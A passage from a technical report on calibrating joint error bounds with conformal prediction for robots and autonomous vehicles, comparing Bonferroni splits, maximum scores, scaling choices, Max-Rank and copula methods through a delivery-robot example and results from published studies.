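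The inequality does not hold when the bounds tend to fail on different runs, but the total failure probability can then exceed 5% only slightly. If the failures were disjoint, three Šidák shares would sum to 5.09%, and no number of bounds could bring the total above −ln(0.95), or 5.13%. The correction's gain is about as small as its risk, so a team that wants an unconditional guarantee has little reason to use it.

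### Where dependence between components comes from

Some conditions make several components worse at once. Darkness and rain degrade the images from which a robot estimates its position and also make pedestrians harder to see. Ries and colleagues name occlusion, distance and poor image quality as sources of error in object detection. *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems and the Effects of Tracking Noise* (2021) lists heavy occlusion and crowded scenes among the common causes of noise in tracking, which links detections of the same object from frame to frame, and studies how this noise affects motion prediction.

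Errors can also pass from one component to the next, because a predictor usually takes a perception system's output as its input. *Trajectory Forecasting from Detection with Uncertainty-Aware Motion Encoding* (2022) gives the example of a road user whose last detected position is far from the true one. A predictor that treats this position as exact processes the jump as real movement, so its predicted path has a large error.

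Other failures affect only one component. *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?* (2023) found larger prediction errors for turning vehicles than for those going straight. In highway recordings, *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that prediction errors were mostly low but occasionally rose during manoeuvres such as lane changes or merging. It also reports that these rises correspond only weakly to what is visible in the scene. In the yard, a pedestrian who suddenly turns round in clear daylight may make the predictor fail while the camera works perfectly. If most of the predictor's failures are like this, they will rarely coincide with the camera's.

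Components may tend to fail on different runs. Suppose the camera fails mainly at night, when the yard is nearly empty and the few pedestrians walk straight through, while the predictor fails mainly in the busy daytime. Both failure rates depend strongly on the time of day, but the failures hardly overlap, so the joint miss rate is close to the union bound.

A shared cause also has to be severe before it creates much waste. In a constructed example, 5% of crossings take place in heavy rain, and the robot's three bounds each fail on 1/60 of all crossings. Assume that rain is the only thing that links their failures. If half of each bound's failures occur in the rain, the joint miss rate is 4.6%, not far below the promised 5%. If *all* the failures occur in the rain, each bound fails on a third of the rainy crossings, and the joint miss rate is

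$$0.05\times\left[1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3\right]=0.035 .$$

That is still twice the 1.67% that would result if the bounds always failed together. Every failure would occur in rain, but on many rainy crossings only one bound would fail.

Safety engineers usually treat shared causes of failure as a danger, because they can make redundant components fail together. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of radar and lidar (a laser range-finder) that both fail to recognise a stationary object because their algorithms cannot separate it from the background. A car with redundant sensors is safe if either sensor works, so it must avoid simultaneous failures. The delivery robot's claim needs every bound to hold, so a single failure is enough to spoil a run. A second failure on the same run does no further harm to the claim, and it leaves one fewer failure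 to spoil another run. Shared causes therefore make the union bound cautious for this claim.

### What researchers have measured

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the correlation between perception errors and prediction errors in real driving logs. One reason is that existing benchmarks typically give predictors curated perception results, according to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), so the perception errors needed for the measurement are missing. Some researchers now inject perception errors into a predictor's inputs or evaluate perception and prediction together, but neither method by itself gives the rate at which two calibrated bounds fail on the same run.

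*er.autopilot 1.0* (2023), which describes the software of an autonomous racing car, shows the same separation in real logs. The developers tested their motion predictor on accurate satellite positions supplied by a rival team, to keep errors from their own perception system out of the result. The prediction error grew with speed. Perception may also get worse at high speed, when images blur, so speed could well be a shared cause of both kinds of error, but this test cannot show that because it excluded perception errors.

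The closest measurements are for networks that perform the same task. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, trained image classifiers on small academic datasets, varying their training data, architecture and starting weights. Even the most diverse networks made errors with a correlation close to 0.60. Using different simulated sensors reduced the correlation, but the errors were still not independent. If two bounds each failed on 2.5% of runs, with a correlation of 0.60, both would fail on about 1.5% of runs, and the joint miss rate would be about 3.5% instead of the union bound's 5%. A position estimator and a pedestrian predictor have different tasks and partly different causes of error, so the 0.60 correlation may not hold for them.

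Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, define measures that would capture the relevant overlap in errors. They ran several object detectors on data from a driving simulator and compared, object by object, the errors made by every detector with those made by at least one. In their example with two detectors, both find a person, only one finds a bicycle, and neither finds a dog. At least one detector is right about two-thirds of the objects, but both are right about only one-third. The second figure corresponds to joint coverage, and a robot's makers could compute it for different kinds of components by counting the runs on which every bound held.

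*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) comes nearer to the robot's problem because it combines assumptions of different kinds. The method starts with a proof that a system is safe if its assumptions hold, for example that its state lies in a certain region and that its motion follows a certain model. While the system runs, a monitor estimates the probability that each assumption holds. The method multiplies the two estimates to get the probability that both hold, which requires a form of independence.

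They report that this independence held approximately in their two case studies, a simulated car climbing a hill and a simulated underwater vehicle following a pipeline. They also say that treating the assumptions as independent is conservative unless their violations share a cause. This exception seems backwards for a claim that needs both assumptions. If each assumption holds on 95% of runs and both always fail together, both hold on 95% of runs, but multiplication gives only 90.25%. The exception fits redundant sensors, where one working sensor is enough and a shared cause of failure makes the independent calculation too optimistic.

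Ruchkin and colleagues also tested rules fitted to joint data, meaning runs that recorded both monitors and both assumptions. When they multiplied, the average gap between the stated confidence and the observed frequency was 0.087 for the car and 0.109 for the underwater vehicle. Logistic regression on the joint data reduced the gaps to 0.049 and 0.070, but a Bayesian rule fitted to the same kind of data increased them to 0.285 and 0.141, so joint data alone did not guarantee a better estimate. Ruchkin and colleagues leave richer models of dependence, such as copulas, to future work.

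The delivery robot's makers could measure the overlap by recording all three errors on another 500 runs. With shares of 1/60, each bound would fail on about eight of them. These would be the same eight runs if the bounds always failed together, but if the failures were independent, the makers would expect less than one run with two failures. Five hundred runs are enough to tell these two cases apart, but with so few failures they would give only a rough estimate of any overlap in between.

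## One maximum score for all components

Once the robot's makers have measured all three errors on each run, they can reduce each run to one number that is large whenever any component did badly, and calibrate that number by ordinary split conformal prediction. This gives one threshold for the whole run, and they don't need to estimate how often the failures overlap.

### The score and its guarantee

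As before, let E_k be the largest error of component k in a run. The three errors differ in size and units, so the makers give each component a scale σ_k, a positive number in the same units as its error. The maximum score of the run is

$$S=\max_k \frac{E_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

A score of 2 means that at least one error reached twice its scale and none went further. The makers have to fix the scales before they look at the calibration runs, for example by using typical errors from earlier test drives.

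Split conformal prediction on the n scores then gives the threshold q, which is the score at place ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Multiplying q by a component's scale turns it back into a bound in metres or metres per second. The largest of several numbers is at most q exactly when each of them is at most q, and so

$$S\le q\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad E_k\le q\,\sigma_k\ \text{ for every } k .$$

The left side concerns one number per run, and these numbers are exchangeable if the runs are, so the rank argument for a single component applies unchanged. If no two scores are equal,

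$$P(E_k\le q\,\sigma_k \text{ for every } k)\;=\;P(S\le q)\;=\;\frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil}{n+1}\;\ge\;1-\alpha .$$

Joint coverage therefore exceeds its target by at most 1/(n+1), however many components there are and however their failures cluster.

*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) gives the same proof for language software in which one model finds names in a text, a second links them to database entries and a third assigns each a type. *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (Rousseau and Messoudi, 2026) describes the score using a box whose sides are the scales. A run's score is the smallest factor by which the box can be scaled and still contain the run's errors. Multiplying the sides by q gives the final bounds.

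The guarantee covers only what the score measures. In his experiments, Kotte computes the scores from each model's confidence in its own output, without checking that output against the correct answer. A threshold on such scores limits how unsure the models are, but not how wrong they are. To measure error, the robot's makers need the true positions, velocities and paths.

### Why dependence needs no model

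Calibrating components separately does not measure how their errors depend on one another. For robots built from separately calibrated modules, *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose* (2026) proposes either estimating the joint covariance of the errors or agreeing on a limit for their correlation.

The maximum score needs neither, because each run contains the errors that occurred together. If fog spoils both the camera image and the pedestrian prediction on one crossing, both errors enter the same score and the crossing counts once. If the two components fail on different crossings, more crossings have high scores and the threshold rises.

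However, the threshold is valid only while that dependence stays the same. Suppose the three bounds always failed together during calibration, on 5% of runs. If each still fails on 5% of runs after a change of site, but never on the same run as another, the joint miss rate becomes 15%. The guarantee no longer holds because the new runs are not exchangeable with the calibration runs. Bonferroni bounds would still keep the joint miss rate within 5% if their individual miss rates did not rise after the move, because the union bound depends only on those rates.

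### An example with 29 runs

Suppose the makers have 29 runs and accept a total miss rate of 0.1. They set the scales at 0.10 m for the camera, 0.05 m/s for the dynamics model and 0.25 m for the pedestrian predictor. The table lists the five highest-scoring of these invented runs. The other 24 score 1.7 or less.

| Run | Camera error | Velocity error | Pedestrian error | Scaled errors | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
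| 8 | 0.13 m | 0.06 m/s | 0.80 m | 1.3, 1.2, 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 21 | 0.28 m | 0.07 m/s | 0.60 m | 2.8, 1.4, 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 14 | 0.12 m | 0.05 m/s | 0.55 m | 1.2, 1.0, 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.21 m | 0.06 m/s | 0.30 m | 2.1, 1.2, 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 26 | 0.11 m | 0.09 m/s | 0.35 m | 1.1, 1.8, 1.4 | 1.8 |

An equal Bonferroni split gives each component a miss rate of 1/30. Each component's bound is then the error at place 30 × 29/30 = 29 in its sorted list, which is its largest recorded error. The joint method uses the score at place 30 × 0.9 = 27, which is the third highest, 2.2 from run 14.

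| Component | Bonferroni bound | Set by | Joint bound | Set by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.28 m | Run 21 | 0.22 m | Run 14 |
| Dynamics | 0.09 m/s | Run 26 | 0.11 m/s | Run 14 |
| Pedestrian | 0.80 m | Run 8 | 0.55 m | Run 14 |
| Required clearance | 1.17 m | | 0.88 m | |

Run 14 sets all three joint bounds, although its camera and velocity errors were ordinary. The joint velocity bound is larger than any recorded velocity error, but the other two bounds shrink by much more than the velocity bound grows, so the robot needs 29 cm less clearance.

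This saving comes from a difference in which errors each method can leave outside its bounds. With 29 runs, no component can have a share below 1/30, and three such shares use up the whole 10%. The makers therefore cannot give the pedestrian predictor a larger share, even though its largest errors take up the most clearance. The joint threshold leaves two of the recorded pedestrian errors outside the bound. Correlated failures do not explain the saving, because the three largest errors occurred on three different runs, so the union bound counts nothing twice.

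The joint method needs only nine runs to give a finite threshold, however many components there are. Even with 29 runs, the true joint coverage is uncertain. If the scores are continuous, it has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 5.4 percentage points.

### How the joint threshold divides the miss rate

The joint method also allocates the miss rate among the components, although nobody chooses the shares. The probability p_k that component k exceeds its joint bound qσ_k is at most α, because any such failure makes the whole run fail. Within that limit, the scales and the data determine the shares.

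In the example, two recorded runs lie above the threshold. The pedestrian error exceeds its bound on both, the camera error on one, and the velocity error on neither. The two runs therefore contain three component failures, two of them on run 21. The shares in a Bonferroni split must sum to at most α, but the implicit shares can sum to more than α when failures overlap.

Changing a scale changes these shares. If the makers had set the pedestrian scale at 0.50 m instead of 0.25 m, the three highest scores would be 2.8 for run 21, 2.1 for run 3 and 1.8 for run 26. The threshold would be 1.8, and the bounds would be 0.18 m, 0.09 m/s and 0.90 m. Both runs above the threshold would be camera failures, and no recorded pedestrian error would exceed its bound. The required clearance would be 1.17 m, no better than under the Bonferroni split. Both sets of scales guarantee 90% joint coverage.

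With a shared threshold, a component whose scaled errors are always small automatically gets almost none of the miss rate, which leaves more for the others. Kotte counts this as an advantage. But the component's bound is then wider than it needs to be, like the velocity bound in the example, and the robot has to allow for that width.

The makers can estimate the shares afterwards by counting how often each component exceeds its bound in fresh runs. They should not reuse the calibration runs, because those also set the threshold. If the pedestrian predictor's true share is 4%, they would expect about 20 failures in 500 fresh runs, with a standard deviation of about four. The count gives only an estimate, and the conformal guarantee for a single component remains no better than α. If another part of the robot relies on the velocity bound alone and needs it to hold on 99% of runs, the makers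 have to calibrate that bound separately.

One objection to scoring a whole pipeline is that it hides the source of the error. *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (2025) argues that treating a multi-stage system as a black box may force engineers to retrain all of it when only one stage is at fault. The maximum score avoids part of this problem because engineers compute it from separate errors and can see which was largest. But they still can't identify the cause from this alone, since a large error in predicting a pedestrian's movement may have begun with a bad detection fed to the predictor.

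### When one component sets the threshold for all

A component with occasional very large errors can widen every bound. If the scales stayed the same but the pedestrian errors on runs 8, 21 and 14 were 1.80 m, 1.60 m and 1.50 m, the three highest scores would be 7.2, 6.4 and 6.0, so the threshold would be 6.0. The camera bound would rise to 0.60 m, more than twice the largest recorded camera error, and the velocity bound would rise to 0.30 m/s. The robot would then need 2.40 m of clearance. The equal Bonferroni split would require only 2.17 m, because the pedestrian errors don't affect its camera and velocity bounds.

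The pedestrian predictor then accounts for the entire miss rate. This lowers its bound to 1.50 m, compared with 1.80 m under the Bonferroni split, but the bounds for the other two components hardly ever fail. If the makers had chosen a pedestrian scale of 0.75 m based on earlier test drives, the threshold would have been 2.1 and the required clearance about 1.89 m. The joint method's advantage therefore depends on scales that reflect large errors as well as typical ones.

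Rousseau and Messoudi describe the extreme case, in which there are no scales. The box is then a cube, and the quantity with the largest errors determines its size, so the bounds on the other quantities are too wide. In *Conformal Prediction for Ensembles*, Ochoa Rivera, Patel and Tewari (2024) consider several models that contribute to one prediction. They similarly criticize any fixed rule for merging scores because it cannot adapt to differences in the models' uncertainty. Their method uses one part of the calibration data to fit a convex region, not necessarily a box, around the scores, and the other part to decide how far to expand it.

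### Predictive Semantic Safety

*Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026) uses one normalised score for a whole procedure, from camera images to the predicted motion of objects. The paper's simulated four-legged robot has to avoid things that are about to move, such as a loose ceiling fixture above an otherwise clear floor.

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, takes recent colour and depth video as input. It estimates when the ceiling fixture might come loose, and a motion model turns the possible times into trajectories. For a stack of blocks hit by a ball and for a row of falling dominoes, the vision-language model predicts the objects' displacement directly.

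The score compares the predicted and true positions of each object j, at each future time τ, for each observation time t_k at which the robot makes a prediction:

$$R=\max_{(j,k,\tau)}\frac{\lVert p_j(\tau)-\hat p_j(\tau;t_k)\rVert}{\sigma_j(\tau;t_k)} .$$

Here p is the true position on the floor plan and p̂ is the predicted one. The position error includes the errors of every stage. If the language model predicts the wrong time for the fixture's fall and the motion model predicts the wrong motion, the score includes their combined effect on the predicted position. The delivery robot's score instead takes the largest of three separate errors.

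The threshold q gives each predicted position a radius of qσ. Kim and colleagues enlarge the resulting disc by the known size of the object and by the spread between the possible trajectories. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the enlarged discs contain all the listed objects at all the listed times. Here δ is their symbol for the miss rate. The proof requires the usual conformal conditions and does not cover objects missing from the list or objects that the robot sets in motion.

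They set δ at 0.05 and used 1,000 calibration trajectories. They tested every method on 150 episodes, made up of 30 physical cases with five starting poses each. An episode counted as safe if the robot hit nothing, even if it stopped and never reached its goal.

| Method | Safe episodes |
|---|---|
| Full method | 99.3% |
| Same method without the conformal margin | 98.7% |
| Same braking manoeuvre, current obstacle positions only | 43.3% |
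| OmniVLA, a learned navigation model | 37.3% |
| Simpler safety filter, current obstacle positions only | 20.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from predicting the event. In one trial, the robot began to brake 2.92 seconds before the fixture came fully loose. With the conformal margin, 149 episodes were safe, compared with 148 without it, a difference too small to show that the margin helped. The safe-episode rate also does not measure how often the discs contained the objects, so it does not directly test the coverage guarantee. The score leaves out the error in how the robot's body follows its commands, and all the experiments were in simulation.

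### Infinite scores for missing predictions

If the system fails to produce a prediction required for the safety claim, Kim and colleagues give that trajectory a score of infinity. The rank argument depends only on the order of the scores, so it still holds with infinite scores last in the sorted list. With 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the threshold is the 951st smallest score. It is finite if up to 49 trajectories lack a required prediction and infinite if 50 or more do.

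The same rule lets the delivery robot account for undetected pedestrians without a separate share of the miss rate. Suppose the robot failed to detect the pedestrian on two of the 24 runs not shown in the table. Those runs take the top two places, so the third-highest score becomes 3.2, from run 8, and the required clearance rises from 0.88 m to 1.28 m. A third such run would make the threshold infinite, and no clearance would be enough to guarantee 90%.

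If a prediction is missing during operation, Kim and colleagues treat the entire floor as potentially occupied. An earlier prediction may stay in use while it remains valid. Otherwise, the controller carries out an emergency response. They do not claim that this response is certified safe.

Leaving out runs with missing predictions would give a smaller threshold and a weaker claim. The box method of Timans and colleagues and *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) both cover only objects that the detector found. So does *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), which replaces the Bonferroni split among the four edges with a maximum score.

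*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) includes untracked pedestrians in its safety claim but accounts for them separately. Its robot adjusts its bounds as it moves through a crowd. The limit on how often the robot comes too close to someone is the sum of the target miss rate, a term that shrinks over time, and the fraction of steps on which the robot was not tracking a relevant pedestrian or had no action it could certify. Calibration does not control that last fraction, so a poor tracker weakens the claim without making the bounds any larger.

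### The nearest existing systems

No published system appears to put perception, dynamics and agent-prediction errors into one score. One obstacle is that the method needs every component's error measured on the same runs. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) recommends the joint maximum whenever engineers can recalibrate the whole pipeline together, and develops its own method for auditors who cannot.

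The nearest match is the parking system in *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026). One network predicts a compressed representation of future camera images for a planned series of steering commands, and another converts it into the vehicle's motion. The score is the largest normalised error over all prediction times and coordinates, including position in metres and heading as an angle. It therefore covers errors in reading the images and in predicting the vehicle's response. It excludes errors from a third network, which locates obstacles, and the system assumes that the obstacles stay still.

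With a miss rate of 0.05 and 1,000 calibration runs, the system committed no safety violations in 288 simulated parking attempts. The conformal margin mattered more here than for the four-legged robot. Without it, the success rate for parking with a tractor and trailer fell from 82.3% to 72.9%, and unsafe episodes reappeared in two of the three test settings. The guarantee has a gap because its proof assumes that the manoeuvre the planner selects is exchangeable with those in the calibration runs, which used recorded actions from experts and controllers. The planner compares many candidate manoeuvres and could favour those whose errors the model underestimates.

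Other systems combine fewer kinds of error. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) takes one maximum over all surrounding agents and time steps, but includes only errors in predicting the agents. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) calibrates the error of a learned dynamics model separately from a check that the system is still in familiar conditions. It divides the miss rate for the dynamics error equally among the time steps.

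## Putting unlike errors on one scale

The maximum score has the same joint coverage whatever scales the makers choose, but the scales decide how wide each bound is.

Suppose two independent normal errors have mean zero and standard deviations of 1 and 10, and the miss rate is 0.05. Without scaling, the score is the larger absolute error, which is nearly always the second. The threshold for both errors is then 19.6, which the second exceeds in absolute value on 5% of runs.

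| Method | First bound | Second bound | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scales | 19.6 | 19.6 | 39.2 |
| Equal Bonferroni split | 2.24 | 22.4 | 24.7 |
| Scales of 1 and 10 | 2.24 | 22.4 | 24.6 |

All three methods meet their 95% guarantee. But the unscaled method bounds the first error at almost 20 standard deviations, and a robot that had to leave room for both errors would need 59% more clearance with this method than with the Bonferroni split.

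An unscaled score for the delivery robot would also depend on the units. If the makers recorded velocity errors in millimetres per second, an ordinary error of 0.1 m/s would count as 100, and the dynamics model's errors would determine the threshold for all three components.

### Tolerances and pilot runs

The simplest scales are the error tolerances in the robot's design. Suppose the designers allow for errors of 0.2 m from the camera, 0.1 m/s from the dynamics model and 0.5 m from the pedestrian predictor. Each error is divided by its tolerance, and a run's score is the largest of these ratios. A threshold of 0.9 means the robot stays within its tolerances with 10% to spare, and a threshold of 1.2 means it needs 0.96 m of clearance instead of 0.80 m.

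Choosing the scales this way uses no data, and the coverage guarantee is exact because the makers fix the scales before calibration. If they deploy the robot only when the threshold is 1 or less, any error that breaks its tolerance also exceeds its bound, so the probability that they deploy the robot and the next run breaks a tolerance is at most 5%. The drawback is that the tolerances don't reflect how large the errors actually are. If the velocity error never exceeds 0.03 m/s, a threshold near 1 still makes its bound over three times as wide as it needs to be.

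The makers can instead estimate the scales from pilot runs, using each error's standard deviation or a high quantile. The guarantee is again exact, because the pilot runs have the same role as training data. If they use 200 of their 500 runs as pilot runs and calibrate on the other 300, the standard deviation of the true coverage rises from about 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points.

A good choice of scales for the robot's errors would be the bounds that an unequal Bonferroni split gives on the pilot runs, since they already account for the required clearance. If the failures rarely coincide, the joint threshold will be close to 1 and the bounds will hardly change. If the failures cluster, the threshold will be below 1 and the robot will need less clearance than under the union bound.

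Sampson and Chan published a two-stage method of this kind in 2024 for predicting several quantities at once. As Wen and colleagues describe it, the first stage trains two models for each quantity, one to predict a low quantile and the other a high one. The distance between the two predictions is the scale. The second stage measures how far each true value lies outside its predicted range, relative to that scale, and calibrates one threshold for the largest of these results. The models use the current input, so the scale can change with conditions and could, for example, be larger for a camera in rain. Rousseau and Messoudi note that the method has exact joint coverage, but that dividing the calibration data leaves fewer runs to set the threshold.

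### Why the calibration runs cannot simply do both jobs

Computing the scales from all 500 runs and then calibrating on the same 500 can go wrong, as a smaller example shows. Suppose there are 19 runs, three independent components and a miss rate of 0.05, and the makers divide each component's errors by the largest one recorded for that component. No calibration score can then exceed 1, and any run that contains a component's largest error scores exactly 1. The threshold is the largest of the 19 scores, which is 1, so each component's bound is its largest recorded error.

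A new run exceeds any one of these with probability 1/20. The joint miss rate is therefore

$$1-\left(\tfrac{19}{20}\right)^3 = 14.3\%,$$

almost three times the promised 5%. The rank argument fails because the recorded runs helped to set the scales and the new run did not. With hundreds of runs and only a few components, each run has less influence on the scales and the damage is much smaller, but the exact guarantee is still gone.

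### Including the new run in the scales

The other way to restore the guarantee, called the transductive approach, is to include the new run when computing the scales. Its errors are unknown, so the method tries every possible value. For each candidate set of errors, it adds the candidate to the n recorded runs, computes the scales from all n+1, and uses them to score every run. It keeps the candidate if its score is low enough compared with the others. When the candidate equals the true errors, the calculation has treated all n+1 runs alike, so the method keeps the true errors with probability at least 1 − α.

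Fan and Sesia (2025), in *Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization*, subtract each error's mean and divide by its standard deviation, both computed over the n+1 runs. A large candidate error also inflates the standard deviation that divides it, so its standardized value always stays below n/√(n+1), which is about 22.3 for 500 runs. If the threshold were above that limit, the method could never reject a candidate and the bounds would be infinite. Fan and Sesia prove that the threshold is below the limit whenever n ≥ 1/α − 1, where α is the miss rate. For α = 0.05, this condition requires at least 19 runs, the same minimum as for a single bound with fixed scales.

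Rousseau and Messoudi use a quantile as the scale instead, because a few extreme errors can distort a mean or standard deviation. They recommend the quantile at level 1 − α. Their method also has a version that avoids trying candidates. With 500 runs and α = 0.05, it works as follows:

1. For each component k, sort the 500 errors. Call the 475th smallest L_k and the 476th smallest U_k.
2. Score each run by its largest value of E_k/L_k, and take the 476th smallest score as the threshold λ.
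3. Use λU_k as the bound for component k.

The scale that includes the new run is the 476th smallest of 501 errors. Whatever the new run's error is, this scale lies between L_k and U_k. Dividing by the smaller number, L_k, can only raise the recorded scores and the threshold, and multiplying by the larger number, U_k, can only widen the bounds, so the resulting box contains the exact region. If L_k is 0.39 m and U_k is 0.40 m for the pedestrian predictor, this shortcut makes the bound about 2.6% wider.

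The method needs scales above zero. On a dataset of births, the model predicted one of four quantities so well that more than 80% of its errors were exactly zero. A related version of the method used the 80% quantile of the errors as its scale, which was therefore zero for that quantity, and coverage fell to 78.9% instead of the intended 90%. The versions that used the recommended quantile level reached 90.5%. A robot component that counts pedestrians could cause the same problem, since its count would usually be exactly right.

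### Ranks in place of magnitudes

An error's rank among the recorded errors has no units, so errors from different components can be compared by rank. Timans and colleagues' Max-Rank method replaces each error with its rank within its component and keeps the highest rank from each run. It then sorts these maxima and takes the one at position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Each component's bound is its recorded error at that rank.

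The idea comes from Peter Westfall and Stanley Young, who in 1993 published two methods for testing many hypotheses at once. Their max-T method resamples the data and records the largest test statistic each time. Calibration runs can replace the resamples, in which case the largest statistic is the maximum score, so max-T also needs scores on comparable scales. Their min-P method uses the smallest p-value. A p-value measures how extreme a result is relative to its own distribution, so taking the smallest one amounts to taking the highest rank. Timans and colleagues point out that several researchers in conformal prediction had used a maximum of scores without recognizing it as max-T.

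Ranks solve the problem of units, but they give every component the same miss rate. In the earlier example with 29 runs, runs 8, 21 and 26 each contained the largest error of one component, so all three have a maximum rank of 29. The third-highest maximum rank is therefore 29, and the bounds are the largest recorded errors, the same as under the Bonferroni split. The maximum score with well-chosen scales needed 29 cm less clearance because it allowed the pedestrian predictor a higher miss rate than the others.

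Timans and colleagues claim that Max-Rank guarantees valid coverage, but the example with 19 runs contradicts this. Max-Rank again sets the three bounds at the largest recorded errors, so it has the same miss rate of 14.3%. In their main argument, they treat the recorded ranks as if they were the true distribution, which is correct only in the limit of unlimited data. In a separate conformal proof, they show that each component's bound is at least as wide as it would be if that component were calibrated alone, which gives coverage of each component but not joint coverage.

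For the robot's three bounds and 500 runs, Max-Rank exceeds the 5% target only slightly. If the components are independent, it normally sets each bound at that component's ninth-largest error, and the joint miss rate is about 5.3%. An equal Bonferroni split uses the eighth-largest error and stays below 5%, but requires about 2 cm more clearance. With 60 independent bounds and 500 runs, Max-Rank uses the largest error for every bound, and its joint miss rate is 11.3%.

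Timans and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations. With independent errors, the method needed roughly 100 runs per bound to keep to its target, and fewer when the errors were correlated. Their simulated Bonferroni correction also missed the target when there were too few runs. A Bonferroni split of conformal bounds cannot miss the target this way, because it returns an infinite bound when the sample is too small.

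Ranking each run against a separate set of pilot runs would make Max-Rank exact, because the rule for computing scores would then be fixed before calibration.

### Copulas

A copula describes how several quantities depend on one another after their individual distributions have been removed. To remove them, a statistician replaces each error with the fraction of errors in its component that are no larger. An error at the 90th percentile becomes 0.9, whether it was measured in metres or metres per second. The copula C then gives the probability that all these fractions stay below chosen levels:

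$$C(v_1,\dots,v_m)=P\big(F_1(E_1)\le v_1,\dots,F_m(E_m)\le v_m\big),$$

where F_k(E_k) is the fraction for component k.

Messoudi, Destercke and Rousseau (2021) looked for one common level v at which C(v, …, v) reaches 1 − α, and bounded each component at the v-quantile of its own distribution. One of the two ways to estimate C is an empirical copula, which counts the recorded runs in which every fraction is at most v. This is nearly the same calculation as Max-Rank, and its coverage is right only in the limit for the same reason.

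A parametric copula assumes a formula for the dependence and fits it to the data. The Gumbel copula has a single parameter θ. With m bounds, it gives each one a miss rate of

$$1-(1-\alpha)^{1/m^{1/\theta}} .$$

At θ = 1 the errors are independent, and the formula reduces to the Šidák correction. As θ grows, the errors become more positively dependent and each component's share approaches the whole of α. For three bounds and α = 0.05, each share is 2.9% at θ = 2, compared with 1.7% under independence. The Gumbel formula is smooth and needs little data to fit, but if the real dependence has another form, even unlimited data will not make the coverage correct.

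Sun and Yu divide the calibration runs in two. They use the first half to estimate each error's own distribution and the second half to estimate the copula. They then search for the lowest levels, one for each error, that cover enough of the second half. Wen and colleagues say this method has a finite-sample guarantee.

The rank argument supports such a guarantee if all the levels rise together, because each run then has a single score. It does not apply to a free search over separate levels. Suppose the second half has 19 runs, α is 0.05, and the first half is large enough to measure the distributions precisely. The search must cover all 19 runs, and the lowest levels that do so correspond to each component's largest error. For three independent components, the miss rate is again about 14.3%.

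The copula method can still work well when there is plenty of data. *Scalable Safe Long-Horizon Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Tonkens, Sun et al., 2023) applied it to recorded pedestrian paths, with about 24,000 calibration samples and 12 future positions in each path. The target coverage for all 12 positions together was 90%. The copula reached 92.6% and the union bound 98.4%, and the copula's regions had about half the total area (204 m² compared with 404 m²).

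They then planned 1,000 simulated robot trajectories, each among five pedestrians. A planner that ignored prediction errors collided in 37.7% of them. The rate was 1.1% with the copula and 0.8% with the union bound, a difference of three collisions. But the robot finished an average of 5.8 m from its goal with the copula and 9.5 m with the union bound.

If the delivery robot's makers had 500 runs, they could use them in the following ways:

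| Method | Runs that set the scales or ranks | Runs that set the threshold | Guarantee for finite samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering tolerances | None | 500 | Yes |
| Scales from pilot runs | 200 | 300 | Yes |
| Scales that include the new run | All 500 | The same 500 | Yes |
| Max-Rank or empirical copula | All 500 | The same 500 | No, only in the limit |
| Gumbel copula | All 500 | The same 500 | No, and the limit also needs the right formula |
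| Copula with two halves | 250 | 250 | Only if all levels rise together |

### Comparisons on real data

Timans and colleagues compared these corrections on the three datasets described earlier, with a target of 90% joint coverage. They trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) and used 20% of the data for calibration. The table shows the average interval width over 100 random splits of the data, with the joint coverage in brackets.

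| Method | Website traffic (3 quantities) | River flow (8) | Product prices (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni split | 46.7 (95%) | 7.18 (92%) | 794 (96%) |
| Unscaled maximum | 53.8 (91%) | 6.76 (90%) | 582 (90%) |
| Gumbel copula | 30.2 (90%) | 6.55 (91%) | 698 (94%) |
| Empirical copula | 34.4 (92%) | 6.32 (91%) | 579 (91%) |
| Max-Rank | 32.3 (91%) | 6.08 (90%) | 564 (90%) |

Bonferroni comes closest to the joint methods on river flow, where the errors are almost independent. It is 6% wider there than the unscaled maximum and 10% wider than the Gumbel copula. On website traffic, the unscaled maximum is 15% wider than Bonferroni and has lower coverage. The unscaled maximum does well on product prices, probably because the errors in the 16 prices are similar in size.

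The Gumbel copula had the narrowest intervals for website traffic, but that dataset leaves only about 227 examples for calibration. The widths also varied so much between trials that its lead over Max-Rank means little. Max-Rank again had the narrowest intervals in a test on the four edges of boxes around objects in driving images. The two copulas took 18 and 63 seconds per trial, and the other methods took about 3 seconds.

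Rousseau and Messoudi ran a larger comparison on 29 datasets with 2 to 16 target quantities each. They also used random forests and a target of 90%, with 15% of the data for calibration and 20 random splits of the data. They report the volume of each region, but volumes in 16 dimensions are hard to interpret, so the table gives them as average side lengths (geometric means) relative to the box λU_k described above.

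| Dataset | Quantities | Unscaled maximum | Sampson and Chan | Fan and Sesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 2 | 940 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| River flow | 8 | 1.82 | 1.02 | 1.35 |
| Water quality | 14 | 0.91 | 1.05 | 0.87 |
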